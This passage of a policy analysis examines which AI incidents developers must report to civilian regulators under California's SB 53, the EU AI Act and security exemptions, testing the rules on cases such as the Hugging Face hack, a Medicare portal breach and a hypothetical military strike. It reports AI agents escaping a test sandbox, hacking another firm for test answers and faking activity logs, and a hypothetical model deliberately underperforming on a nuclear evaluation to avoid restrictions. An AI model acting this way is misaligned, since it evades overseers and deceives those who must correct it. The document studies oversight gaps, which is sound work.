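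The act's penalties also depend on who discloses the data and why. The most serious offence requires an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or a reason to believe that the disclosure will do so. A company that sends a safety report to OES would be unlikely to face that charge. But a lesser offence covers federal contractors and their employees who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even without such intent. Several leading AI developers have federal contracts, so good motives may not protect them.

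### A nuclear-safety test that the developer can't fully report

Suppose the San Francisco company tests another unreleased model with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US warheads. This is realistic, since the NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in 2024. Cleared scientists ask the model about warhead design, and it answers badly. On 9 March 2027, cleared engineers at the company read the log of the model's reasoning and discover that it could have answered correctly but deliberately did not, to avoid new restrictions. The log also contains one of the correct answers.

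The company concludes that this deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident under SB 53. The company must report it to OES by 24 March.

The log contains Restricted Data, so the company cannot upload it to OES's portal. Marking it confidential would not help, because a state's confidentiality exemption does not authorise anyone to receive federal secrets. An OES official with an ordinary clearance would still need authorisation for Restricted Data, and the portal would need federal approval to store it.

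The company should first secure the log and tell the NNSA. It can then draft a report without the nuclear content. SB 53 requires only four short items, which makes this easier. The company might write that on 9 March it discovered that a frontier model had hidden its abilities during a safety evaluation, and that it considers this evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The Energy Department should review the draft before the company files it, because even the subject of the test might be classified.

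If the reviewers approve the draft in time, the company meets its state deadline without revealing a secret. OES learns that a model deceived its developer, but perhaps not that the deception concerned nuclear weapons, the fact it would most need to judge the danger. If the reviewers object to every version, federal law overrides the state duty and OES may receive nothing. If they haven't answered by 24 March, the company could file a notice saying only that an incident has occurred and amend it later, but only if it is confident that the notice is unclassified.

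Suppose instead that the NNSA was not involved, and the company's staff, none of whom had clearances, found a plausible warhead calculation in the log. They could not tell whether it was correct or still secret. The sensible course would be to stop circulating the log and call the Energy Department before sending any technical detail to a state or to the AI Office. A federal nuclear agency would then know more than the civilian AI regulator, but only because the company chose to call it.

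### Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

European governments also rely mainly on general military oversight. In the United Kingdom, the civilian rules that require employers to report workplace accidents do not apply to members of the armed forces injured on duty. Instead, the Defence Safety Authority, part of the Ministry of Defence, can convene an inquiry into a serious accident, and the ministry often publishes the report with redactions.

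Military accident inquiries can reveal quite a lot about a failed machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. Its findings, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several factors, including the system's broad classification criteria, the battery crew's training and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. An AI developer could learn something from that account, but the public would probably have been told less if the missile had missed and the airmen had survived.

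In Germany, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces can demand information and files from the defence ministry, which may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. The commissioner publishes a yearly report, and any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through superiors. A soldier who thought a drone classifier was unsafe could therefore report it before it hurt anyone. But this depends on a soldier noticing the fault and deciding to write, and the commissioner's job is to protect soldiers' rights and help parliament oversee the forces, not to collect reports of software faults.

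The Netherlands goes further by letting an independent civilian body, the Dutch Safety Board, investigate military accidents. After a mortar shell exploded during an exercise in Mali in 2016 and killed two Dutch soldiers, the board reported in 2017 that there were serious failings in how the defence ministry had bought, checked and stored the ammunition. The defence minister resigned shortly afterwards. The board also investigates civilian accidents, so it could in principle connect a flaw in a military AI system with one in a hospital or a factory, but it can only investigate incidents it knows about.

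### Whether oversight inside the defence system is enough

Defence officials can argue that existing oversight makes a civilian regulator unnecessary. NSPM-11 bases public trust in the armed forces on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for how their people use AI. Military investigators have clearances and can read logs that OES cannot. A commander can ground a faulty drone the same day. Inspectors general can investigate commanders, and congressional committees can question all of them in closed session and cut their budgets. On this view, reporting to a state emergency office would risk a leak, and the office could do very little with the report.

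This is largely right about who can fix a weapon. The NNSA could do more about the withheld warhead answers than anyone at OES. But the argument depends on the internal bodies having enough staff and independence. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. Gallego had to ask whether the group in charge of autonomous warfare employed anyone dedicated to analysing civilian harm. The Defense Secretary can also stop an inspector general's investigation on certain national security grounds, but must then tell Congress why.

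Even well-staffed oversight would not ensure that the developer's other customers learn of a fault, because investigators, inspectors general and committees have no general duty to warn them or even to tell the developer. For example, the army might find that a general-purpose model fails to recognise vehicles half covered in snow, while a mountain rescue service is using the same model to search for buried cars. If the army does tell the developer, the company has a commercial reason to fix the model for everyone, but classification may prevent it from explaining the fix or admitting that the older version is unsafe.

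The House draft would have the Pentagon's programme emphasise sharing lessons "as appropriate", which permits a warning to civilians but does not require one. An official could often write such a warning without mentioning the operation that exposed the flaw. But telling a rescue service that the model misses snow-covered vehicles would also show an enemy how to hide a tank, and the army might reasonably want to fix its own copies before any warning goes out.

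## Weapons-related incidents that no civilian authority must be told about

The four questions are whether the use is in scope, whether the event is reportable, who receives the report and who may read it. Applying them to seven incidents shows which clause decides whether a company must tell a civilian authority. Two of the incidents happened in 2026. The other five are hypothetical and set in 2028, when the EU's rules for sensitive uses and all three state laws will apply, assuming the law doesn't change before then.

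### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off part of their safeguards and confined them to a closed test environment. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Pho's report for Mission Local.

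Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, two days after a security alert led its staff to them. A week later it added that the more capable of the models involved was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. A longer account followed on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July had not understood what the team's observations meant.

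California had the only state law in force. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Without serious harm, only the law's deception category could have applied.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the conditions for deception in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts did not show whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, because the hack had caused little financial loss and no injury.

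The case for a report became stronger in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It is awkward to hold that view while maintaining that the incident showed no material increase in risk, though a company could reply that a break-in at one firm falls far short of 50 deaths. OES kept to its position, and a spokesperson told Pho that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation anyway.

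The outcome in California therefore depended on the clause that makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, not on a security exemption. The legal research institute LawAI points out that no public data confirm that the main model passed the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so it is not quite settled whether the law applied.

OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch think it did, though they accept that the Act's wording is a problem for their view. The only listed harm that could fit is serious harm to property, and the Act seems to cover only physical property. They rely instead on the Commission's guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, so they infer that a breach can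 count when the model is the attacker as well as when it is the target. They also argue that incident reports exist so that the AI Office learns about risks it cannot otherwise see, and the Court of Justice does interpret EU laws in light of their purpose. But OpenAI could answer that the guidelines are not law, and that a duty backed by fines must be clear from the law itself.

The internal prototype did most of the damage, but on a literal reading the Act does not cover a model that nobody has placed on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, played a smaller part: its agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data. Bastians and Herbosch think that Sol's part more naturally triggers the duty to report, which then extends to information about every model that played a significant role. If they are right, OpenAI had to report the hack partly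 because it had released Sol two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and it might not have had to report the same hack by the prototype alone.

The Commission did not need to settle either point before asking questions, because it can request information from a provider even without a serious incident. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews first reported the story in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, and the AI Office sent them after finding the companies' voluntary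 disclosures insufficient. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, during testing, unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

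A way to break encryption would be a powerful tool for a spy or a thief, so this finding concerned a cyber weapon capability. On the facts made public, neither company had to report it as an incident under any of the AI laws, because the weaknesses had harmed nobody and nothing in the statement suggests that a model had escaped, deceived its developer or malfunctioned. In the EU, the exclusion for testing before release probably also applied.

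Other civilian laws do not require these flaws to be reported either. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Both rules apply once someone has broken in. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own products that attackers are already exploiting, but these flaws were in other people's cryptography, and nobody is known to have exploited them.

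A civilian regulator may learn part of the finding later. If either company assessed how someone inside the company could misuse the model, it must send OES a summary within about three months. If it releases the model in Europe, the AI Office should receive the relevant test results in a Model Report. Both documents would have arrived too late to help anyone replace a vulnerable system.

Telling the government first was probably the right choice, because a public account could have helped attackers, and the government could start protecting its own networks. The government also acted on at least part of what it knew. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to newer standards faster, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a US briefing, The Record reported. But the US government had no duty to warn anyone.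 Intelligence agencies can have a use for a flaw that nobody else knows about, and a company that reports only to them lets them decide who else needs protection.

The harm requirement was again the deciding clause. Oddly, a break-in at one company created at least an arguable duty to tell the AI Office, while a discovery that could affect much of the internet did not.

### A dangerous test result and a foiled plot

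The San Francisco company's pathogen test is not reportable, because it harmed nobody and the model hid nothing. OES gets only the quarterly summary of internal-use risk. LawAI notes that the law requires summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing risk less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about any duty that applies only once a company has assessed a risk. A careful company therefore tells the state more than a careless one whose model is just as dangerous.

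Now suppose the company has released the model, and in June 2028 a customer bypasses its safeguards and gets the same kind of help. The police arrest him before he makes anything. The use is clearly in scope because the model is on the market, but the harm that both sets of laws require has not occurred. California's 24-hour warning requirement does not apply either.

Bastians and Herbosch want European providers to report any material increase in biological risk, and they suggest that a purposive reading of the current Act might already require it. That argument is harder to make for this plot than for the Hugging Face hack, because the Commission's guidelines add a category for cyberattacks but nothing comparable for biological weapons. The AI Office might therefore learn of the plot only through an updated Model Report.

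The police do know about the plot. They may know more than the company, if they find the conversations on the man's laptop before the company finds them in its logs. But none of the AI laws requires the police to tell OES or the AI Office, and an investigator building a criminal case has little reason to think of either.

### A strike that kills civilians

In September 2028 a US military unit uses a commercial frontier model to choose targets within a set area. The developer supplies the model under a contract with the Pentagon and also sells it to the public in Europe and America. No human approves the individual targets. The model selects a building, and the strike kills 60 civilians.

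The model did the same thing in both versions. In one, the commander had good reason to believe that militants were using the building, and the strike was lawful. In the other, the strike was unlawful because the commander ignored a credible warning that families were sheltering there.

The state laws exclude lawful federal activity, so the developer has nothing to report in the lawful version. In the unlawful version the exclusion does not apply, and the developer probably has to report in all three states, provided that the killings would count as murder if a human had carried them out. The duty therefore depends on what the commander knew, which the developer may never learn and which would not help an engineer understand the model. A secrecy term in the contract could then remove the duty in California but not in New York or Illinois, though the developer still could not send either state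 anything classified.

Reporting duties under European law do not depend on whether the strike was lawful. Article 2(3) excludes the military targeting system, but the developer still has duties for the underlying model because it sells that model to European civilians. Article 55 does not expressly limit serious incidents to those inside the Union, so on a literal reading the developer might have to tell the AI Office about 60 deaths in an American operation. No court has considered such a claim, and the developer could cite both the military exclusion and American secrecy law in response.

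Within the armed forces, the duty to report an unlawful strike is firmer than the duty to report a lawful one. The Pentagon's law of war directive, as issued in 2020, requires units to report credible allegations of violations up the chain of command. Civilian casualties from a lawful strike would go into a yearly count, if the law requiring that count is still in force, but the count need not mention AI.

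### A stolen model

In October 2028 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers. The developer discovers the theft within a week. Nobody has been hurt, and the thieves have not yet visibly used the model.

The developer has no duty to tell any of the three states until the theft results in death or bodily injury. That condition is hard to defend because a state that learns of the theft only after someone has been harmed has lost the chance to prepare, and the developer may be unable to tell that the attacker used its model.

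Europe comes closer to requiring a report. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice should tell the AI Office within five days if its model weights are stolen. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of weights among the Code's serious incidents, and most signatories will probably read the Code that way. A developer that has not signed may feel freer to stay silent, since the Code is voluntary, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses.

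If the model was on a system that held defence information, the developer must report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Otherwise the developer does not have to report it, though it would be sensible to call the FBI or the civilian cyber agency, CISA. The planned federal reporting system would presumably accept a voluntary report.

### One product in an army and a police force

Suppose a company launches face recognition software in an EU member state in January 2028 and sells it to the army and the police. In March the software wrongly matches a driver at an army checkpoint to a wanted bomber, and soldiers shoot the driver dead. In May the police run the same version on recorded camera footage. It makes the same kind of error, and officers seriously injure an innocent man while arresting him.

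The company must report the police incident within 15 days of learning of it, because identifying people by their faces is a high-risk use. Reports about policing normally go to the data protection regulator. The death in March was the more serious harm, but the company does not have to report it under the Act, because the words "in so far as" in Article 2(3) exclude the army's use but not the police's.

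So the regulator learns of only one of the two errors. It can ask how the software misidentified the man in May, but the company does not have to volunteer what happened in March, and the army may have classified the records. If the regulator had known about the checkpoint error in March, it could have asked the police to stop using the software before they injured anyone. State law would not help in a similar case in California, because this kind of software is not a frontier model.

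### The results compared

The strike and the face recognition product each have two rows because the answer differs between the two versions or the two users. "No duty" in the military column means no general defence rule requires a report.

| Case | EU AI Act | State laws | Federal voluntary route | Military chain | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | Duty disputed, but OpenAI reported | Not reportable, according to OES | Would now be a control incident | No duty | Both companies published accounts |
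| Weaknesses in cryptography | Probably no duty | No incident report, perhaps a later summary | Companies told the government | No duty | Announcement without details |
| Biological weapon test | Model Report, if released | Quarterly summary only | Unclear whether the planned system will cover it | No duty | Short summary, if released |
| Foiled biological plot | Perhaps an updated Model Report | No duty | Planned system may cover jailbreaks | No duty | Perhaps at trial |
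| Lawful strike | System excluded, model arguable | Excluded | Not a control incident | Casualty count | Casualty figures, if published |
| Unlawful strike | System excluded, model arguable | Probably reportable, subject to contract and secrecy | Not a control incident | Law of war report | Only if someone releases or uncovers it |
| Stolen model | Five days under the Code, though disputed | No duty until someone is hurt | FBI or CISA | 72 hours if defence systems are affected | No duty |
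| Face recognition, army | Excluded | Not a frontier model | Not covered | Internal inquiry | Whatever the army releases |
| Face recognition, police | Report within 15 days | Not a frontier model | Not covered | None | Partial access on request |

The only firm duty to report to a civilian AI regulator is the one for the police. Every other entry in the first two columns is either "no" or open to reasonable legal dispute, except for the summaries and Model Reports, which arrive later and depend on the company's own assessments.

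### Which gaps come from security exemptions

The table has four causes behind it.

| Cause | Where it decides the case | Effect of repealing every security exemption |
|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | The hack under state law, the cryptography, the biological test, the foiled plot, the stolen model | None |
| Excluded purpose | The lawful strike, the army checkpoint | Closes part of the gap |
| Contract or classification | The unlawful strike | Removes California's contract clause but not federal secrecy law |
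| A recipient with no duty to pass the report on | The cryptography, the foiled plot, both strikes | None |

In five of the seven cases, the developer lacks a clear duty to report mainly because too little harm has occurred. Even if lawmakers repealed every security exemption in all four laws, a company would still not have to file an incident report on the pathogen test or the foiled plot. Repeal would change who could read some documents. Without the confidentiality exemption, for instance, a journalist could ask OES for the quarterly summary about the test, and OES would have to justify each passage it withheld. In three of the cases, another obstacle is the EU's exclusion for testing before release, which protects research rather than security.

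Repealing Article 2(3) would have the most effect on the face recognition software, because the death at the checkpoint would become a serious incident involving a high-risk system and the company would have to report it. Repeal would do little about the strike. The EU's list of sensitive uses does not include choosing military targets, so repeal alone would not make the targeting system high-risk. In the states, removing the federal-activity exclusion might not make the lawful strike reportable either, since a killing that is lawful in war is not murder. Ordinary targeting errors, in which an officer approves a model's recommendation, would remain unreported in both the EU and the states.

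California could delete its contract clause without action by Congress, which would bring its law into line with those of New York and Illinois. But the state could not authorise a developer to reveal classified information. Depending on how much of the operation was classified, the developer in the unlawful strike might be able to tell OES that 60 people had died, only that an incident had occurred, or nothing.

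Most of these laws permit one part of government to share incident reports with another but do not require it. OES may send reports to several state and federal bodies, but LawAI observes that OES has no authority to send them to other developers exposed to the same failure. Under Article 78(5) of the EU Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement. It could in principle have told American officials about the Hugging Face report under such an arrangement, but it was not obliged to. Arnold and Llerena argue that the public gets little in return for the cost to a company of writing a report if the report stays in an agency with limited powers.

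The seven cases were chosen to test the rules, so a count of five out of seven does not estimate how often each cause operates. The public record of 2026 is also a poor guide to frequency. Outsiders know about the hacks that fell below the harm thresholds because the companies or their victims talked about them. An error in an army system that fell under Article 2(3) would leave no comparable public trace, so the absence of known examples is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

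### Whether voluntary disclosure already fills the gaps

One could argue that the gaps do little damage because companies disclosed so much in 2026 without a clear duty to do so. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face hack two days after its alert, then published a long technical report and let outside researchers investigate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The public learned far more from these accounts than it would have from a report to OES, which needs only four short items and stays confidential.

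An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the system behind Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which publishes figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The agent took public and non-public data but no personal information, according to the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them.

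| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check. | 84 |
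| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it. | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before it told the agency. Fischer and Presta report that the company later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese said both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice were unacceptable. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

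A legal deadline would have helped, but less than critics suggest. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, and the government had still taken nine days to pass the message upwards, the prime minister's office would have known after about 66 days instead of 92. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a reporting duty that starts at discovery cannot shorten that period. OpenAI was also partly responsible for the nine days inside the government, because it emailed a public inbox, where its message looked like any other tip. A named recipient who expected such reports would have saved most of a week at no cost.

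OpenAI also treated similar events differently. It reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. It also reported that agents had taken over a German website in May, a Commission spokesman told The Brussels Times (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). But it filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident that month, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). As of October, OpenAI had not said whether it told the office about the Australian breach. There may be good reasons for each decision, but outsiders can't see them, and a regulator can't rely on reports with unexplained omissions to count incidents.

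A company that discloses voluntarily can also decide what outsiders may examine. Pho writes that METR and its partner Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. The two organisations also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, the questions that matter most for accountability. Arnold and Llerena add that an open company attracts more scrutiny than a secretive one, which gives both companies a reason to disclose less in future. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents and asked California to strengthen the reporting law. Even the company with the longest record of voluntary disclosure does not seem to think voluntary disclosure is enough.

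Outsiders also prompted many of the disclosures of 2026. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Reuters revealed the takeover of the German website, and Google spoke about its Gemini model only when a newspaper called. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as the developers themselves, as sources of public disclosure. The victim of a hack may notice it, but a pathogen test inside a company has no victim to notice it, and neither does a stolen copy of a model that nobody has used yet. A failure under a secret defence contract may have many victims, but none of them can tell that an AI system was involved.

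## Ways to close the gaps

A legislator who wants civilian authorities to hear about more weapons-related incidents can change the harm threshold, the security exclusions, the list of recipients or the secrecy rules. The harm threshold matters most, because it is the main reason developers in five of the seven test cases had no clear duty to report.

### Near misses and events inside the company

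In its September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The three states could do much of this by deleting the words that make a loss of control or a theft of weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. The EU would have to rewrite its definition of a serious incident and narrow its exclusion for testing before release. Internal use matters because a company's strongest model is often one it hasn't released yet. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

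Requiring companies to report events that could have caused harm would not be unusual. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts such events as incidents. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires companies to report an incident that "is capable of causing" severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would let the threshold vary with the model. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk. It would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours about any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the developer had claimed that its safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons, it would have to report the customer who bypassed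 them in the foiled plot, whether or not he had made anything. However, a developer with a vague case would have little to report. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed models, so it would miss the San Francisco company's pathogen test.

Industry's main objection is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad reporting triggers make serious cases harder to spot and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their concern is fair if there really were hundreds or thousands of escapes from test environments in a single summer.

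A narrower definition of a near miss would solve most of the problem. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, covers a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. A developer would not have to report an escaping agent that its firewall stopped, but would have to report one that reached a chemical plant and failed only because a valve had rusted shut. Regulators would learn less about which safeguards work, but companies could share that information voluntarily.

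### Findings about what a model can do

Moran's bill would also require developers designated by the Commerce Department to report, within seven days, findings that a model could materially help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The duty would apply if those people otherwise lacked the ability and the help was on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. A similar clause covers cyberattacks on important software and infrastructure. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

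The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, is closer to the state laws. It copies most of their definitions but drops the injury requirement for loss of control and stolen weights. The two bills would catch different cases:

| Case | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack | Report within 72 hours, if it was a "loss of control" | Report within seven days |
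| Weaknesses in cryptography | No incident report, perhaps a quarterly summary | Report within seven days |
| Biological weapon test | Quarterly summary at most | Report within seven days |
| Foiled biological plot | No duty | Report within seven days |
| Lawful strike | Excluded as lawful federal activity | Probably no duty, though the bill has no military exclusion |
| Stolen model | Report within 72 hours | Report within seven days |
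| Face recognition software | Not a frontier model | No duty unless the department designates it |

Neither bill is close to becoming law, and both lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The House referred Moran's bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

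A company could avoid a duty to report findings by not looking for problems, which is also the weakness of the quarterly summaries. Companies that test carefully may already tell the government what they find. As of July 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its second level of protection, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A reporting duty alone would therefore add least where testing is already thorough, and could discourage testing elsewhere.

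The remedy is to require testing as well as reporting. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months and also examine risk from internal use. These assessments are expensive, but the bill requires them only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Legislators could also keep reports from becoming routine by requiring one only when a model crosses a danger threshold that none of the company's earlier models reached.

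### A necessity test instead of an excluded purpose

A necessity test would replace the "exclusively" test in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. The government would have to show, case by case, why security prevents the ordinary rule from applying. In the face recognition case, the army would have to explain why it could not tell a regulator that the software had misidentified a driver. It might have good reasons to hide the checkpoint's location, but probably not the version number of a product that the police also use.

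ECNL argued for such a test for national security during the negotiations. It pointed out that the Act sets basic requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and does not tell a state how to run its security policy. It also asked whether face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as military, which matters less if the government must justify each exemption. But ECNL mentioned strict necessity and proportionality only in its explanation. Its proposed article said just that EU law would still apply, so a court would have had to supply the test.

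Governments could object that nobody can run such a test in time, because a developer with only days to report cannot weigh national security and a product regulator would need secret evidence to do so. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a workable procedure. Its security exemption applies only where the exemption is required to safeguard national security, and a minister can sign a certificate saying that it is. People directly affected by a certificate can challenge it before a tribunal, and the data protection regulator publishes a record of certificates. An AI law could use the same procedure for incident reports alone, which would intrude less on member states' control of security than applying the whole EU AI Act to their armies.

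American states could not adopt this test, because a state legislature cannot require a federal agency to justify its secrecy to a state official. Congress would have to create it.

### Security clauses in three other laws

Other lawmakers have drawn the boundary differently:

| Instrument | Operative words | Effect if the EU AI Act used them |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024), national security | States "shall not be required to apply" it to activities "related to" national security interests | Covers mixed uses too, but expects the activity to comply with human rights law |
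| The same convention, defence | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside its scope | Removes the word "exclusively" and adds no condition |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Excludes AI "only" for defence or national security, as specified "by Presidential Decree" | Makes the government define the excluded category in a legal instrument |
| NIS2 directive (2022) | Duties "shall not entail the supply of information" that would harm essential security interests | Lets a company withhold details but still makes it report |

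Adopting the convention's wording would mostly make the gaps worse. "Related to" is much looser than "exclusively", and a developer rarely knows enough to judge whether the human rights condition is met, which is also the problem with the word "lawful" in the American state laws. The convention's research clause is more useful. It leaves out systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the EU had used that rule, the argument over escaped test agents would be about whom the test could have hurt, instead of whether a company had meant to test in the real world.

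The Korean wording would make it harder for a company to choose its own label, because the label would have to match the decree. The benefit would depend on the decree, which could be as broad as the clause it replaced.

NIS2 has the best model for incident reports, but a legislator should copy only the sentence in the table. The directive also lets governments exempt specific companies that serve only bodies working in security, defence or law enforcement. The face recognition company sells only to an army and a police force, so its government could exempt both sales, and the regulator would lose the one report it now gets.

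### A count from the armed forces

The House draft of the 2027 defence bill includes a Pentagon AI incident programme, and Congress could add a sentence requiring the Pentagon to send a civilian body a yearly count of AI incidents. This would take little extra work, because the draft already has the Pentagon prepare totals for Congress. The House Armed Services Committee explains that the programme would amend title 10, the permanent code of military law, so it would not depend on each year's bill. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* suggests that other federal agencies might copy the programme, which would make shared definitions more valuable.

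Defence officials have a reasonable objection even to publishing only the number of incidents. If the count jumps from 5 to 60 the year after a new drone enters service, an enemy learns that the drone is unreliable. Civilians would also learn rather little from the count, since 60 incidents could be 60 misread images or 60 crashes.

Splitting the total would help with both problems. The Pentagon could keep figures on purely military systems among cleared officials and give the civilian body, after a year's delay, a separate count of faults in products that civilians also use. A regulator that saw 12 such faults would know to ask which products had them. Security services can operate under this kind of disclosure. Britain's intelligence agencies, for example, must report their errors in using surveillance powers to an independent commissioner, who publishes yearly totals.

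In Europe, national parliaments would have to create this duty. The EU would struggle to impose it on defence ministries because its treaty leaves national security to the member states.

### Cleared staff in civilian offices

One argument for keeping reports inside the security agencies is that a state emergency office could not understand a weapons report. This is true of most such offices today. For example, probably nobody at California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) could tell whether a step in a warhead calculation is correct.

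But the office needs different expertise. It has to know which specialist to call, whether other products share the fault, and whether anyone has fixed it. It could do that with a few cleared people and a secure reading room. Since 2010 an executive order has let federal agencies sponsor clearances for state officials, normally up to Secret. Vetting takes months, and a state that receives two reports a year might reasonably object to the expense, so the three states could share one team. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise suggests funding to help officials protect and analyse the information they receive.

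The same staffing problem affects GovAI's recommendation for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which the EU does not require. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one board that could conduct such investigations in the United States. Under a separate U.S. Senate draft (2026), a cabinet secretary would have up to 60 days after a new board member's appointment to decide whether to restrict that member's access to classified information, before the member sees any in a closed session. An investigation into an escaped military AI agent could then include civilian engineers without giving every one of them access to the whole file.

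Investigators also need evidence. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve and to make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Without a reliable way to trace agents, a hospital attacked by one can report the attack but not whose model caused it. Military contracts should also have to let suppliers preserve data, since an agency that orders a supplier to delete its logs would defeat both recommendations.

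### Forwarding reports in both directions

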